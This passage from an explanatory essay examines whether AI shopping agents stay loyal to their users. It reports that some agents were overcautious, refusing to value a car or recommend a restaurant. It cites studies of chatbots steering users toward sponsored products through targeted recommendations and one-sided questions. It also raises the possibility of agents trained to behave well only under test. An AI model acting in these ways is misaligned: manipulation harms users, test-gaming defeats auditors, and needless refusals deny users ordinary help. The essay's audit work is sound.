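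Withholding data can prevent some targeted steering. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor. A shop's assistant can't make that distinction if the user's agent sends it no clues about her income, though it may still favour the sponsor for everyone. Withholding data also protects the user less from her own agent's maker, because the agent needs to know a lot about her to choose well for her.

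Genasci Smith and colleagues also want agents to carry short-lived credentials for a single task. A shop could then verify who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. Today an agent usually presents the user's own login, so the shop can't tell when the agent exceeds its instructions. A credential limited to buying one kettle for up to £25 might persuade some shops to admit agents. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would have the US standards agency NIST develop such credentials, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it would not require agent makers to use them.

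### Memory and permissions that can move

After years of use, a personal agent holds information such as which brands its user has returned and when she can take deliveries. Kapoor and colleagues expect this information to tie users to their agents more strongly than any website does today. If a user could move it to another agent, her current agent's maker would risk losing her as a customer if it favoured its partners.

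One proposal, the Human Context Protocol, would connect assistants to a separate memory manager. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans to build a working version and test it on a few uses.

The threat of leaving only works if users suspect disloyalty. The memory a user moves to a new agent may also be biased. If her old agent steered her to one brand for a year and recorded that she prefers it, the new agent would inherit that preference. Permissions are harder to move than memories, since a bank or shop grants them to a particular company and may want to vet the new one. The old agent's permissions should also expire, or two companies will have access to her accounts.

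### Signed records

An agent could keep a log of the offers it found, the one it bought and what its user approved. If the agent's maker signs each entry and includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, nobody can later remove or change an entry without leaving a mismatch. In Riedl and Desai's example, such a log would show that the agent had seen the item at $425 and paid $450.

The signature proves that the entry is unaltered, but the entry may have been false or incomplete from the start. An agent that never searched the cheaper shop would have an accurate log with no sign of a better offer. Shops could sign their offers too, which would stop an agent's maker from inventing a high price for a rival shop to make a partner shop look cheap. The log would still not show why the agent chose as it did, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what influenced it.

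Few users would read these logs, but a regulator could compare thousands of them and find a pattern that no single shopper could see. The privacy risk is considerable, since a complete log records everything its owner considered buying. Keeping the log on the owner's device and publishing only the fingerprints would reduce that risk.

### Payment by the user alone

In the earlier example of a 5% commission, the maker earned £1.35 on the £27 kettle, which cost the user £2 more than the £25 one. If this happened four times a month, the maker would earn £5.40 and the user would lose £8. A £6 subscription in place of the commissions would leave both better off. However, only the £6 would appear on her bank statement, so the free agent would look cheaper.

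A subscription does not by itself create a duty of loyalty. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four providers accepted defined duties such as loyalty, and paying for a higher tier generally bought more use of the product on the same legal terms. By contrast, Greenwood notes, companies that make software for law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because clients could otherwise lose legal privilege. Companies can evidently accept limited duties of this kind when their customers won't buy without them.

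Proving that nobody else pays the maker is also hard. A maker might charge a subscription and still own a shop, sell advertising elsewhere or accept money from a phone manufacturer. An outside accountant could check for commissions, but a maker that favours its own shop may not record any payment for doing so.

### The same task with and without a commission

A paired test measures the agent's behaviour directly. The auditor has the agent do the same task many times, such as choosing between two similar kettles. In half the runs, the auditor tells the agent in its instructions that its maker earns a commission on one kettle. The user's request, the prices and the descriptions stay the same, and the agent starts each run with no memory of the others. The auditor picks at random which kettle pays the commission, so that a famous brand doesn't distort the result. If the agent chooses a kettle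 more often when it pays a commission, the commission caused the difference.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the share of runs in which the agent buys the kettle without a commission, and *p*₂ the share with one, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs in each group. A standard correction for counting whole purchases raises this to about 1,600, or 3,200 in total. At an assumed 10p a run, the test would cost £320. Detecting a one-point change would take about 39,000 runs in each group.

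Small tests can therefore miss a lot. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Comparing two groups of 100 trials can reliably reveal a difference of about 20 percentage points. That is more than enough to detect Gemini's gap between rich and poor users, but not the effect of a commission that changes one purchase in twenty.

Matching individual runs can reduce the number of runs needed. If the agent makes the same choice in 90% of matched pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point change. If its choices are close to random, matching barely reduces the number of runs.

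In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) applied a similar method to travel advice. One model wrote sales messages for a travel company that earned commissions, and other models played travellers deciding whether to accept a holiday. Each traveller also considered the same holiday with a plain factual description. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller (p = 0.003). With a Llama model, the rise was 3.50 points, which was inconclusive with so few pairs. A larger set of 270 pairs showed a significant rise of 2.96 points for the Llama model (p = 0.008).

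These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary bookings, because Liu chose cases where the traveller was nearly undecided. The message that served the commission was also more persuasive than the plain description, so the comparison changed two things at once. A test of loyalty should use the same agent both times and remove only the commission.

An outside auditor can do this with a bare model but not with Muse, because only Meta can change Muse's instructions and contracts. The auditor could compare shops that pay Meta with shops that don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A good audit of a finished product therefore needs the maker's cooperation, or a law that requires it.

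### What the tests miss

The most serious gap is that an agent may be biased only in conditions nobody tested. It might favour partners only for purchases over £500, for wealthy users, or in December. An audit of Gemini 3 Pro that used only poor customers would have missed most of its preference for sponsored flights. Testing every combination of 20 kinds of product, five price ranges, four kinds of user and 12 months would mean 4,800 tests. At 3,200 runs per test, that is more than 15 million runs. Even if the agent were perfectly loyal, about 240 combinations would look biased by chance.

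Auditors can test a random sample of combinations instead. That gives a fair estimate of the average bias, but can easily miss a large bias in a rare situation. A maker could also train an agent to behave well whenever a task looks like a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during tests. Attestation would not expose this, because the same program would be running during tests and in normal use.

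Auditors also have to check the questions an agent asks, not just whether its recommendations fit the customer's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that in 40 simulated shopping cases, an instruction to ask the kind of one-sided questions described earlier raised the sponsored product's share from 40% to 70%. A judge model examined 20 of the resulting recommendations and rated every one consistent with what the customer had said. A separate check of whether the question covered the main trade-off caught the problem. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit, changed no choices.

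Users are unlikely to notice such influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted them and 22.4% of the time with ordinary search placement. Most did not notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect.

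However, influence is easier to establish than harm. *Selective Elicitation* reports that the chatbot's users were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. An audit of purchases would also have difficulty establishing harm unless one offer was clearly worse, such as the same kettle at a higher price.

Auditors should also publish their code. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight test from its written description, they found three errors that had produced no warning and that the description did not rule out.

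### The Loyal Agents project

Loyal Agents, a collaboration between Stanford and the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, is working on several of these safeguards. Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists portable memory, legal duties, revocable permissions and a neutral service that would rate agents among the project's areas of work. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop with people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa, among others. Participants committed to developing common building blocks for authorisation and tests of whether agents follow their users' preferences.

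The project's most concrete result so far is Greenwood's set of 47 test scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini a contract that set out its duties to the user, along with a file of spending limits and approved shops. In April 2026, a judge model graded the agent as passing 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In every scenario, the agent met the requirement to let the user confirm or correct a transaction.

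In all seven failures, the agent was too cautious. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only make purchases from particular shops. It refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason. A user would soon stop using an agent like this, even though it wouldn't cheat her.

The scenarios provide much less evidence about loyalty. Only three contained the signs of a conflict of interest that the scoring program looked for. The agent passed all three, but an agent that gave in to commissions half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. An earlier version of the program gave passes for resisting a conflict even when it had found none, and Greenwood corrected this before the April run. The model also had explicit instructions to be loyal, so the results indicate how well it follows such instructions, but not whether a company with partners to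 please would write them.

Greenwood had no finished Loyal Agents prototype to test, so he used GPT-4o mini instead. He acknowledges that the scenarios don't cover hidden instructions in web pages, long interactions or incentives from the model's training. Consumer Reports has built some demonstrations. Its *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* describes one for sending feedback to companies, made with the customer-service software company Genysys, and its *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes shopping prototypes made with the payment companies Visa and Skyfire. These demonstrations are useful for working out designs, but they don't measure loyalty.

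### Public models, open standards and market rules

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that users and small companies can obtain loyal agents without public help, and they propose three kinds of intervention. In one, governments would fund computing power and capable models that no platform owns. This would reduce the maker's conflict of interest, although a publicly funded model could serve a government's interests instead. Kapoor and colleagues raise this concern about Chinese open models, which must follow the Communist Party's rules.

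Kapoor and colleagues also want open technical standards. An agent would carry credentials that describe its capabilities and tools and link it to someone accountable for it, probably without revealing the user's name. Independent clearinghouses would process transactions between agents, watch for fraud, collusion and injected instructions, and help users who had lost money. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become platforms, because each would do only one job. That is too optimistic, since card networks also do one job and still have a lot of power over shops.

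Their proposals for market regulation are the only ones that address the £3 directly. Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the screens that people use, and perhaps require platforms to offer APIs to authorised agents. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

Kapoor and colleagues also consider the objection that loyal agents are infeasible because of the technical difficulty, the profit motive and the record of past attempts to decentralise the internet, which have often failed. They accept that these are serious obstacles and offer their interventions as a response. They add that agents have an advantage over earlier alternatives to platforms, because a user can have an agent work across several services without persuading everyone she knows to switch. A company with a good enough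 model could therefore start offering such an agent without the platforms' agreement.

The reply's claim about starting alone has held up only partly. ByteDance and Meta both launched agents without such agreement and attracted users, but large platforms blocked the agents within weeks. If companies of that size can't keep their access, a small maker of agent advocates probably needs the market rules before the public models. The reply is weakest on loyalty itself. Public computing power would let more people build agents, and open standards would help identify them, but someone would still have to check whether each agent chooses the £25 kettle or the £27 one.
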